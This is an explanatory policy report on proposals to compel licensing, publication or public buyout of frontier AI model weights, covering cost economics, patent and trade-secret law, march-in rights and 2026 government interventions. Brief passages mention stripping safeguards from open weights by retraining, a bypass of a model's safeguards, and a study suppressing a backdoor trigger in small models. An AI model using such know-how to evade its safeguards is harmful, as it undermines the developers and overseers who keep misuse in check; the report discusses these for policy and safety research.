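# Compulsory release or public buyout of frontier AI model weights: the proposals, their economics and their safety risks

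## What model weights are and what a government could do with them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A developer produces them by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve the program's predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The companies that build them mostly keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet.

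Several proposals would change that by law. Some would force developers to license or publish their weights. Others would have the state buy the weights and make them free to use, or nationalise the developers. Much of this borrows from patent law. Under a compulsory licence, the state permits others to use a patent without the owner's consent, normally for a set payment. Governments can also buy patents, and the US government has "march-in rights", the power to require licences on patents for inventions that federal money helped fund.

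### Hosted and downloadable models

People who use a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to computers that the developer controls, and the model runs there and returns answers. The developer can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, raise the price, replace the model or switch it off. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, relied on this control in 2026 with two related models. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users away from those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and monitors use so that it can shut down attacks that succeed. A developer can't apply any of these controls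 when the model runs on someone else's computers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term for models whose weights people can also freely modify and fine-tune (train further on their own data). An industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026) uses nearly the same definition, although it promotes open weights and *Beyond the Binary* raises concerns about them. Once the weights are published, people copy and share them, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards by training the model further. A licence may forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. For example, Chinese military users allegedly adapted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it (Özcan et al., 2025).

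Models can be open to different degrees. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a range from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download under various terms. Many people think "open source" should also require releasing the training data and code, which few developers do. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, including the weights, computing hardware, data, source code and the people who do the work. A law that compelled the release of weights alone would let recipients run and adapt a model, but they could not rebuild it from scratch and would not have the team that could build the next one.

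### What a copy costs and what a model costs

Copying weights costs next to nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is much more expensive, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, and a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory holds only about a seventh of them. The model therefore needs at least eight such chips, at tens of thousands of dollars each, and every answer uses chip time and electricity. According to a Lawfare article about China's AI exports, one country can give weights to another virtually for free, but they are useless without the technology around them. Training costs far more than running the model. Nobel and colleagues write that a rival who builds on open systems can save years of work and billions of dollars.

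AI models, like medicines and software, have a large fixed cost and a small marginal cost. The developer pays the fixed cost once, however many people use the model, while the marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user. Many people can use the same weights at the same time without getting in each other's way, although two users cannot have the same second of chip time. If the price equalled the marginal cost, everyone who valued the service at more than it costs to provide could use it, but the developer would never earn back the cost of training. The developer therefore charges more, and some people who would have paid the marginal cost go without. Economists call the benefit lost in this way deadweight loss.

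Suppose a model costs $80 million to train and is obsolete after a year, and serving one customer for that year costs $10. A million people would each pay up to $100, a second million up to $60 and a third million up to $30. At a price of $100, the developer sells to the first million and earns $90 million after running costs. At $60, it sells to two million people and earns $100 million. At $30, all three million buy, but the developer earns only $60 million. It therefore charges $60, which leaves $20 million after training costs. The third million people go without a service that costs $10 to provide and is worth $30 to each of them, so the deadweight loss is $20 million.

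The private value of this model, what it earns its owner before training costs, is $100 million. Its social value, what it is worth to everyone including the owner, is $140 million, because each of the first million customers would have paid $40 more than the price. If the government forces the price down to $10 after training, social value rises to $160 million, but $100 million moves from the developer to its existing customers, leaving the developer with an $80 million loss. A developer who expects this will not train the model, so the public loses the $140 million and saves only the $80 million that training would have cost.

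In real markets, developers already charge different people different prices, with free versions and cheaper small models, and this shrinks the loss. But the example leaves out follow-on innovation, the later work by anyone that builds on the model. Some of that work needs the weights themselves, which a hosted service does not sell at any price. The example also assumes everybody can run the model as cheaply as its developer can. If running a downloaded copy costs $35 a year, the third million gain nothing from publication.

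### Ownership, possession and use

A law can separately change who owns the weights, who holds a copy, and who may use the model. Ownership here means the legal right to decide what others may do with the weights and to charge them for it. Holding a copy means having the file. Meta kept its ownership and its right to forbid military use, but neither gave it control over copies that other people already had.

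A compulsory licence to use model weights does not by itself give the licensee a copy of them. Patent law makes this easy to overlook, because a patent office publishes a description of every invention it protects, which gives a manufacturer with a compulsory licence something to start from. Weights are secret, so a licence to use them is of little use unless the developer is also ordered to hand over the file or run the model on the licensee's behalf.

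| Instrument | Who owns the weights | Who holds a copy | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | The developer, who receives a set payment | The developer, and licensees if the law also orders delivery | Licensees, on the terms the state sets |
| Publication | Whoever owned them before | Anyone who downloads the file | In practice, anyone with enough computing power |
| Buyout | The government, or nobody if it gives up the rights | The government, and others if it shares or publishes | Whoever the government allows, normally everyone |
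| Public ownership | The state, through its control of the developer | The developer, as before | Whoever the developer, now under public control, chooses to serve |
| Restricted access | The developer, as before | The developer, and sometimes approved parties | Approved parties, under conditions |

Governments can combine these measures. A government that buys the weights can publish them or keep them secure and give access to only a few laboratories. It can also order publication without buying the weights, so that the developer still owns them but anyone can have a copy. Proposals for a public stake in the AI companies need not involve transferring the weights at all. Unlike the other measures, publication cannot be undone. A government can sell its shares, let a licence lapse or withdraw an approved user's access, but it cannot take back a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

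### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. They come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which offer them to the public only as hosted services. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. Their main developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose latest release was reported on 22 October in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that such models attract customers with lower prices and the freedom to host and customise them. American companies including Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and OpenAI have also published weights, though OpenAI has not published those of its best models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nobel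 and colleagues take this as a sign that Meta's commitment to publishing weights may not last.

The developers made all of these releases voluntarily. No government appears to require a private company to publish frontier weights. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom in July 2025. They found safety codes, voluntary risk guidelines and content controls, but described no duty to publish. That survey is more than a year old, but the interventions of 2026 did not add such a duty and mostly delayed or narrowed access.

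### Government intervention in 2026

The American measures began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and said was too dangerous to release broadly. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to select those partners. Under one clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's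 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted as weaknesses that the order did not define a covered model and that major developers could decline to join.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Officials had told the company of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive. Outsiders therefore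 know its grounds mainly from Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

An order of this kind can only work on a hosted model. Anthropic was able to cut off every user by itself within hours. If the weights had been public, people everywhere would have kept running their copies even if Anthropic had fully complied.

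OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad release in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, and the text of the June order contradicts its claim. Still, OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and has kept it secret, so the official description is hard to check.

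China's government has encouraged open-source AI while considering tighter controls on AI exports. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster warns against overlooking the second goal. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October, Beijing proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned or restricted technology exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), one of the commerce ministry's reasons is to stop the misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own. The draft would ban the export of that technology and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's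 proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the proposal as aimed at the top-ranked models, and the ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, explains how the ministry would apply the rules to model weights. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use one through a website, app or programming interface would not. This is nearly the reverse of the June directive, which cut off foreigners' use of a hosted service. Publishing weights as open source would qualify for an automatic licence or similar relief, with approval more or less on filing, and technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. Chinese developers could therefore go on publishing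 much as they do now, but the state would have a procedure it could later tighten. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry promises to adjust the list regularly, including by removing technologies that are no longer advanced. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

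## The case for compelling developers to license or publish their weights

People who would compel developers to share their weights usually begin with the training data. A language model learns to write from books, encyclopaedias, newspapers, computer code and forum posts, and most of the people who wrote them never agreed to this and received nothing for it. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made the general argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that most of what anyone produces today depends on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, so society has a claim to much of the resulting wealth. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth applied a similar idea to AI in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), arguing that developers draw on freely shared material, return little to the people who made it, and may damage the source. There is some evidence of damage. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues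 (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Many programmers were now getting their answers in private conversations that nobody else could read.

Trade secret law also protects developers on more generous terms than patent law offers inventors. To get a patent, an inventor has to publish how the invention works, and the exclusive right ends after about 20 years, whereas a trade secret is protected without publication for as long as it stays secret. A developer can therefore learn from the public record and keep the result secret indefinitely. Advocates of compulsion want developers to give something back, as inventors do when they publish.

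Another argument for compulsory release is that it would make businesses less dependent on a few suppliers. A company that builds a legal or medical product on a closed model has to accept the developer's prices and rules, and the developer may launch a competing product. In June 2025 Anthropic abruptly cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, had to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A year later, every user of Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. In both cases, a business with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the models.

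Critics of the argument about training data usually reply that every author learns from others, and that a novelist who has read a thousand novels doesn't owe anyone the manuscript of the next one. Advocates can fairly answer that the public at least gets to read the novelist's book, and that no novelist copies nearly everything ever written. But the argument doesn't establish what the public is owed. The weights are also the product of the developer's engineering and a great deal of computing power, so the public has a claim to only part of their value, which a tax or a dividend could pay in money. Huang and Siddarth themselves suggested disclosure, contributions of good data to the commons and forms of shared ownership. If the debt is owed to humanity, licensing the weights to a few American companies would not repay it. Publishing them would come closest, because people in every country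 could download them, but publication is irreversible.

The argument about dependence supports a narrower measure than publishing the weights. A business that fears losing its supplier needs a reliable right to use the model, and perhaps its own copy, but it does not need everyone else to have one.

### How a compulsory patent licence works

Article 31 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets the conditions for compulsory patent licences. The WTO's members confirmed in 2001 that countries may choose their own grounds for granting one. One example is India's licence on Nexavar, a cancer drug for which Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees a month.

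Natco, an Indian maker of generic drugs, first asked Bayer for a licence. Article 31 normally requires an applicant to try to negotiate one on reasonable commercial terms, although a government can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. Bayer refused, and Natco applied to the Indian patent office, which had to judge the case on its individual merits. In March 2012 the office granted the licence on three grounds in Indian law: too few patients were getting the drug, the price was not reasonably affordable, and Bayer did not make it in India. Natco had to sell a month's supply for no more than 8,880 rupees.

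The treaty also limits what the licensee gets. The licence covers only the purpose for which the state granted it and must be non-exclusive, so Bayer could keep selling Nexavar and licensing others. Natco could not sell the licence to another company, and a licensee must produce mainly for the domestic market. The owner receives "adequate remuneration", which must reflect the licence's economic value. The patent office set Bayer's royalty at 6% of Natco's sales. The owner can challenge both the licence and the payment before a court or another independent authority. Bayer did so, and in 2013 an appeal board upheld the licence but raised the royalty to 7%. The state can end a licence if the reasons for it disappear and are unlikely to return.

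A US statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the federal government, or a contractor working for it with its authorisation, use any US patent without asking the owner, although the country has no general compulsory licence for patented products that cost too much. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the use and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The threat of competition can itself lower prices. During the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy generic copies of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer roughly halved its price to the government.

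Section 1498 covers patents and copyrights but not trade secrets, and it applies only to use by the government or on its behalf. An agency might rely on it to run a model for its own work if the developer's objection rested on a patent or copyright, but the agency could not use the statute to supply the software industry with weights.

### Licensing a secret file

Natco needed only permission from the Indian state, because its chemists already knew how to make the drug and Bayer's patent described the compound. With a frontier model, a state must also order the developer to deliver the weights and the software and technical details needed to run them.

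Governments faced a similar problem with Covid-19 vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend several kinds of intellectual property protection during the pandemic, including for trade secrets. That month Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents while the pandemic lasted, but this did not give other manufacturers its production methods. Afrigen, a South African company backed by the World Health Organization, had to develop its own version of the vaccine from public information and made its first laboratory batches in early 2022. In June 2022 the WTO's members agreed to ease the rules on patents, but they did not order companies to hand over secret know-how.

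Olga Gurgula and John Hull argued in 2021 for closing this gap with compulsory licences on trade secrets. The owner would have to share the manufacturing information with selected producers, who would pay for it and keep it confidential. TRIPS requires countries to protect secrets against dishonest commercial practices, but does not expressly forbid such licences. Critics pointed out that a company's staff could not pass on much of their know-how by sending documents, and that an unwilling company might teach its rivals slowly or badly. They also warned that secrecy cannot be restored after a leak.

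The first of these objections is much weaker for model weights. The file contains nearly everything a licensee needs to run the model, so the licensee doesn't have to learn how to train one. A one-terabyte file takes about a quarter of an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection. But the danger of leaks is greater, because a thief with a copy of the weights needs only rented chips to use them, rather than the factory, specialised materials and regulatory approval needed to use a stolen vaccine recipe.

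A compulsory licence on weights would therefore need terms that patent licences don't have. The state would have to decide how securely licensees must store the file, who may check, and whether licensees may retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Developers replace their models every few months, so the order would also have to specify whether it covered later versions. Ending the licence would be harder too, because a licensee told to delete the file could keep a hidden copy and run it in private, whereas a drug company that loses its licence can no longer sell the drug openly. The more licensees there are, the more a compulsory licence resembles publication.

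American pesticide law lets a company benefit from a competitor's safety data without receiving a copy. The maker of a new pesticide must give the government expensive safety studies. After an initial period of exclusive use, a competitor can rely on those studies in its own application if it offers to pay for them, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two companies cannot agree. A similar law for AI could require developers to run their models for licensees at a regulated price. This would deal with high prices and sudden cut-offs while keeping the safeguards in place. It would not help researchers who want to examine the weights or hospitals that cannot send their records to an outside company.

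The state would also have to set the royalty, which is hard for a product with a high fixed cost. In the earlier example, a model costs $80 million to train and $10 a year to run for each user. A million people are willing to pay $100, another million $60 and a third million $30. If licensees compete until their price equals the running cost plus a royalty for each user, a $20 royalty makes the price $30. All three million people buy, but the developer earns only $60 million. Recovering the full $80 million requires a $40 royalty, which raises the price to $50, more than the third million will pay. Existing customers save $10 each, but the deadweight loss is as large as before. A lump sum would avoid this, because licensees could then charge $10, but in practice the government would usually have to pay it.

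### March-in rights

March-in rights come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal funding. In exchange, the agency that funded the research can require them to license those patents to others on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse.

An agency can march in only if the owner has failed to take effective steps to turn the invention into a usable product (which the Act calls "practical application"), is not meeting a health or safety need, is not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations, or has broken the rules that favour manufacturing in the United States.

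Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's newsletter, sets out the march-in procedure. The agency first writes to the patent owner to request an informal consultation, and the owner has 30 days to respond. Within 120 days of the consultation, the agency must either begin formal proceedings or drop the matter. If it goes ahead, it sends a formal notice, and the owner can reply, ask for a hearing and dispute the facts. The head of the agency then decides, and the owner can appeal. If the ground for marching in is a failure of practical application, the Act suspends the decision until all appeals are over. So five months may pass before the formal case begins, and a frontier model could easily be out of date by the time the case ends.

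No agency has ever completed this process. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in since 1980 and refused them all. Most concerned the prices of medicines. The best-known recent case concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost uninsured patients up to $178,000 a year. Researchers at the University of California had made the underlying inventions with money from the health and defence departments. Petitioners argued that, at that price, the drug was not available on "reasonable terms", as the Act's definition of practical application requires. The health department replied in March 2023 that the drug was widely available on the market. It added that marching in would probably not be an effective way to lower the price, because the procedure was long and the patents had limited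 time left.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance that would let agencies take price into account. About 91% of the 51,762 comments supported it, but this is weak evidence of public opinion because GAO found that 98% of the comments repeated one of nine templates. Of the 1,022 original comments, 656 supported the guidance and 366 opposed it, and all 52 universities that commented opposed it. By December 2025 NIST had not finalised the guidance and had no timetable for doing so, because the agencies did not agree.

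The universities mainly worried that companies and investors would avoid inventions if the government might later intervene. American Action Forum, a think tank, argues in *Invoking March-in Rights* that even a threat to march in will deter the investors who turn laboratory discoveries into products. Supporters answer that the power is useful as leverage. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, told Higher Ed Dive that march-in rights could bring in generic competitors and serve as a "check on the system". Neither side can point to results, because the government has never exercised march-in rights. A later section covers the effects of other compulsory licences on later invention, which are better documented.

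The closest the government has recently come to using the power is its dispute with Harvard University. On 8 August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused Harvard of disclosing inventions late, neglecting the preference for American industry and failing to bring inventions into practical use. He said the department would begin the march-in process and take ownership of any inventions Harvard had not properly disclosed. Harvard had until 5 September to list every patent from federally funded research. The university has disputed the accusations. Higher Ed Dive estimated the patents at stake could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

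Lawyers doubted that the department had followed the rules. JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* explains that an agency must try to settle the matter informally before starting a proceeding, and that its formal notice must give the facts of the case and the proposed licence's field of use. Lutnick's letter did not follow that procedure. Quarles adds that only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from other departments. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the government had set out no legal theory and that its motive appeared political.

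The threat does not appear to have led to a licence or a change of ownership. *Executive Branch Focus on Federally Funded Inventions*, a November 2025 note from the law firm Crowell, says that no attempt to use march-in rights has ever succeeded, and GAO repeated in February 2026 that no agency had exercised them. Still, if the power were extended to AI, a government could similarly threaten a developer with the loss of its weights over a quarrel that had little to do with access.

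Under current law, march-in rights would barely apply to frontier models. They cover unexpired patents on inventions made with federal funding, whereas companies train frontier models mostly with private money and keep the weights as trade secrets. It is also doubtful that weights, which are a long list of learned numbers, are patentable. Developers do patent some methods. Google, for example, has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but it paid for the research with its own money. Even if a federal grant had led to a patented training method, marching in would let others use the method but would not give them the weights.

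Few medicines meet such conditions, even though federal funding is much more common in that field. Of the 883 new drugs approved in the United States between 1985 and 2022, only 68 had any patent that disclosed federal funding, according to a study cited by GAO. Only 18 disclosed it in all their patents, and the study assumed that only these drugs could fall to generic prices through march-in. In computing, a developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. GAO also cites research finding that some firms never patent their most important innovations.

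### Conditions on public money

Supporters of march-in rights could apply the underlying principle, that public funding should bring public benefits, without relying on patents. A government can make releasing the weights a condition of a grant or an allocation of computing time. The developer then knows the terms before training starts and can refuse the support.

The European Union tried a version of this in 2024, when its Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four small companies €250,000 each and a share of eight million hours of computing time on two European supercomputers. The EU expected the winners to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, published the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. In the United States, the National Science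 Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced in August 2025 that they would give $152 million in money and equipment to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The project aims to build fully open models for scientists, so their release is part of what the public is paying for.

The government may already have some rights of this kind over models made under ordinary federal grants. The general rules on grants let it obtain and publish data produced under an award, and authorize others to use the data for federal purposes. It is uncertain whether weights count as data in this sense, but these rules fit weights better than march-in rights do, because they do not depend on a patent and they include a right to obtain the material.

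Governments can also ask for money instead of weights. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Lutnick wanted taxpayers to receive half the profits from university patents that came out of federal research. NIST then issued a call for funding proposals under which recipients may have to pay royalties or share revenue with the Commerce Department. Crowell points out that the Bayh-Dole Act does not provide for revenue sharing. An advocate of the collective-knowledge argument might accept such a payment, but it would not help people who need the model itself.

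These programmes are far too small to reach the frontier. Two million hours of computing time, the average share in the European competition, is worth perhaps $4 million at $2 an hour. The leading companies spend many times that on a single model and can do without the grant. Public money would give a government bargaining power only if it provided something these companies could not easily buy elsewhere, such as large amounts of electricity or access to a national supercomputer. At today's scale, conditions on funding can produce useful open-weight models but will not get the best closed ones released.

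### Access to an indispensable input

Competition law can reach companies that have never taken public money. In the European Union, a dominant company sometimes has to deal with its rivals. In the leading case, Oscar Bronner, which published a small Austrian daily newspaper, wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. The Court of Justice held in 1998 that refusing a rival access is unlawful only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to the rival's business. Bronner failed on the last point. The newspaper could be sold by post and in shops, and Bronner would have had to show that a second delivery network was uneconomic even for a rival as large as Mediaprint, not just for a paper with a small circulation.

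When the input is intellectual property, the courts have generally also required that the refusal hold back a new product that customers want. In a case against Microsoft, they accepted that holding back technical development was enough. The European Commission found in 2004 that Microsoft had kept rivals out of the market for office servers by withholding the information they needed to work with Windows. Microsoft claimed that some of this information was a trade secret but still had to supply it, and a court upheld the decision in 2007. The order covered descriptions of how the programs communicate, but not source code. Microsoft only agreed to satisfactory terms in October 2007, three and a half years after the Commission's decision.

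A developer facing a claim for its weights would probably answer that they are not indispensable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind. The duty also applies only to dominant companies, and it may be that none of the three is dominant. An applicant could reply that one model has no substitute for some purposes, as may have been the case with Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026. That argument would be stronger if one company pulled far ahead and kept its lead until the lawsuit ended.

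Hosted access would be easier to claim than the weights themselves. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app run on Android Auto, its software for car screens. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for other businesses to use as well. A company like Windsurf, cut off from a service that developers sell to everyone, could try to rely on this ruling if it could prove that the developer was dominant. Weights that a developer has never offered to outsiders would probably remain under the stricter Bronner test. American courts are even more reluctant to require sharing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised a general duty to share essential facilities, and warned that forced sharing could weaken the incentive to invest.

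In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman suggest that lawmakers should regulate parts of the AI industry more like railways or telephone networks instead of waiting for such cases. Their proposal includes rules against discriminating between customers. This approach would address the complaint about dependence more directly than a right to the weights, because most businesses want to use a good model at a fair price and don't want to run it themselves.

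### Carrying open-source terms over to models

Programmers who publish their code could set their own terms for its use in training AI. Much free software comes with a "copyleft" licence, which lets anyone use and change the program but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. In 2025 Grant Shanklin, Luciano Floridi and colleagues, working with Yale's Digital Ethics Center, proposed a "contextual copyleft" licence, under which a developer that trained a generative model on the licensed code would have to release the model openly as well. This form of the collective-knowledge argument is attractive because it rests on the wishes of the people who did the work, and the state only has to enforce their licence.

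This approach, however, works only if developers need permission, because a copyright licence can attach conditions only to acts that copyright would otherwise forbid. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training of models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which requires no permission. If that reasoning also covers computer code, an American developer can ignore the new terms. The licence would have more force in the European Union, where copyright owners can reserve their works from commercial text and data mining. A developer that wants to mine reserved code there needs permission, which the owner could grant in return for openness.

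Even then, developers could leave the code out and train on the plentiful code available elsewhere. A developer that used it anyway would more likely face damages or an order to stop than an order to publish its weights. It would also be odd if the author of one small program, among the millions in a training set, could force the release of a frontier model. The proposal would work better if a large share of programmers adopted the licence, because developers would find it harder to do without all their code. Shanklin and colleagues accept that an open model is easier to misuse directly than ordinary open software, and they would pair the licence with regulation of how people use AI.

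### Publishing small relatives of large models

The mildest form of compulsion would let laboratories keep their frontier weights private. In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at Martian, a company that studies how models function, propose that any laboratory that releases a frontier model should also have to publish a small "analog" of it. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters (learned numbers). The laboratory would train it on the same data with the same objectives, and then use distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. It would have to publish the analog under a permissive licence within one to three months of the frontier model's release, with a general description of the data and the scripts or documentation needed to reproduce the work.

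The proposal is meant to help safety research. Outside scientists could look for ways to detect or prevent bad behaviour in the small model, and the laboratory could apply them to the large one. The paper describes an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the proposal. They took a small model with a hidden "back door", a trigger phrase that set off harmful behaviour, and found a change to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They then translated the change for two larger models with the same flaw, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%.

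The difference in size was modest, though. The larger models, at 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, were three and six times the size of the small one, which had 0.5 billion. In another experiment that the paper cites, the largest step was from 1 billion to 8 billion. An analog at 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's size would have to stand in for a model 20 to 200 times larger. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at the largest scale, and call for continued testing. If a frontier model's dangerous abilities are the ones its small analog lacks, outsiders won't find them by studying the analog.

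The proposal also underestimates its cost. It estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. Of that, $70,053 pays for 5,700 hours of chip time for training. But Meta reported using about 1.46 million hours to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on some 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). An analog trained on all of a frontier model's data would need a comparable amount of chip time, which would cost about $18 million at the proposal's hourly price, or about $3 million at $2 an hour. A leading laboratory could afford this, but it would be a noticeable expense for a small company that had just reached the frontier.

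Developers might also object that an analog would reveal trade secrets, help people attack the large model or take away customers. Upadhyay and colleagues answer that the cap on size keeps the analog from being a commercial substitute, and that the delay leaves time for a security evaluation. They cite Meta, which reported no measurable loss of revenue from its hosted service after releasing its Llama models. Meta is a poor test because it earned its money from advertising and had little hosted revenue to lose. A laboratory that depends on selling access has more to lose, particularly if many of its customers have simple tasks that a good small model can handle.

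A much weaker analog would give researchers a useful model to study at a much lower risk than publishing the frontier weights. It would do little to address the other arguments for compulsion. The people whose writing trained the large model would receive only the weaker one, and a business that depends on the large model could still suddenly lose access to it.

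## The case for buying the weights and making them free to use

Buying the weights would answer the main economic objection to compulsory release, which is that a developer who expects to lose its model will not train it. In the earlier example, the government could pay the developer the $100 million the model would have earned and then publish the weights, leaving the developer as well off as before. All three million people could use the model for about $10 a year, and anyone could build on it. The developer would also have no reason to go to court, because it could refuse the offer.

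No economist or government appears to have proposed a buyout of AI weights in detail. Recent American ideas do not involve buying the weights. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very early talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, which would leave the weights with the company. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would encourage developers to publish their weights by giving them legal protection. The case for a buyout therefore has to draw on older work on patents, mostly the scheme in economist Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998), which was designed with medicines in mind.

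### How Kremer's auction works

Officials free to set the price of a patent might offer too little once the inventor had paid for the research, or pay too much to companies that lobbied well. Kremer therefore proposes having other companies bid for the patent and using their bids to estimate its private value.

An inventor who wants to sell a patent pays for an auction in which companies submit sealed bids. The government works out the patent's private value from the bids and offers the inventor that value times a fixed markup, which Kremer thought should be at least two. The inventor can refuse and keep the patent. If the inventor accepts, the government usually puts the patent in the public domain, where anyone can use it for free. But it sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid. The inventor receives the marked-up price in both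 cases.

The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. If the government published every invention, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids would not be a reliable guide to the patent's value. Because the winner may have to buy, a company that bids too high can lose money, and one that bids too low can miss a good deal. A lower bid would not reduce the winner's price, because the second-highest bid sets it.

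The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. To put Kremer's algebra into numbers, suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $2 billion and $10 billion, with any value equally likely, while the owner knows the exact figure. Without a markup, an owner will accept $6 billion only if the patent is worth less than that, so a company that bids $6 billion gets a patent worth $4 billion on average. Bidders therefore offer less and more owners refuse, until bids fall to $2 billion and nobody sells. If the markup doubles the bid, a $6 billion bid becomes a $12 billion offer, which every owner accepts, so companies can safely bid the average value of $6 billion. Kremer notes that this works less well if a few patents may be worth far more than the rest.

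### Why Kremer would pay double

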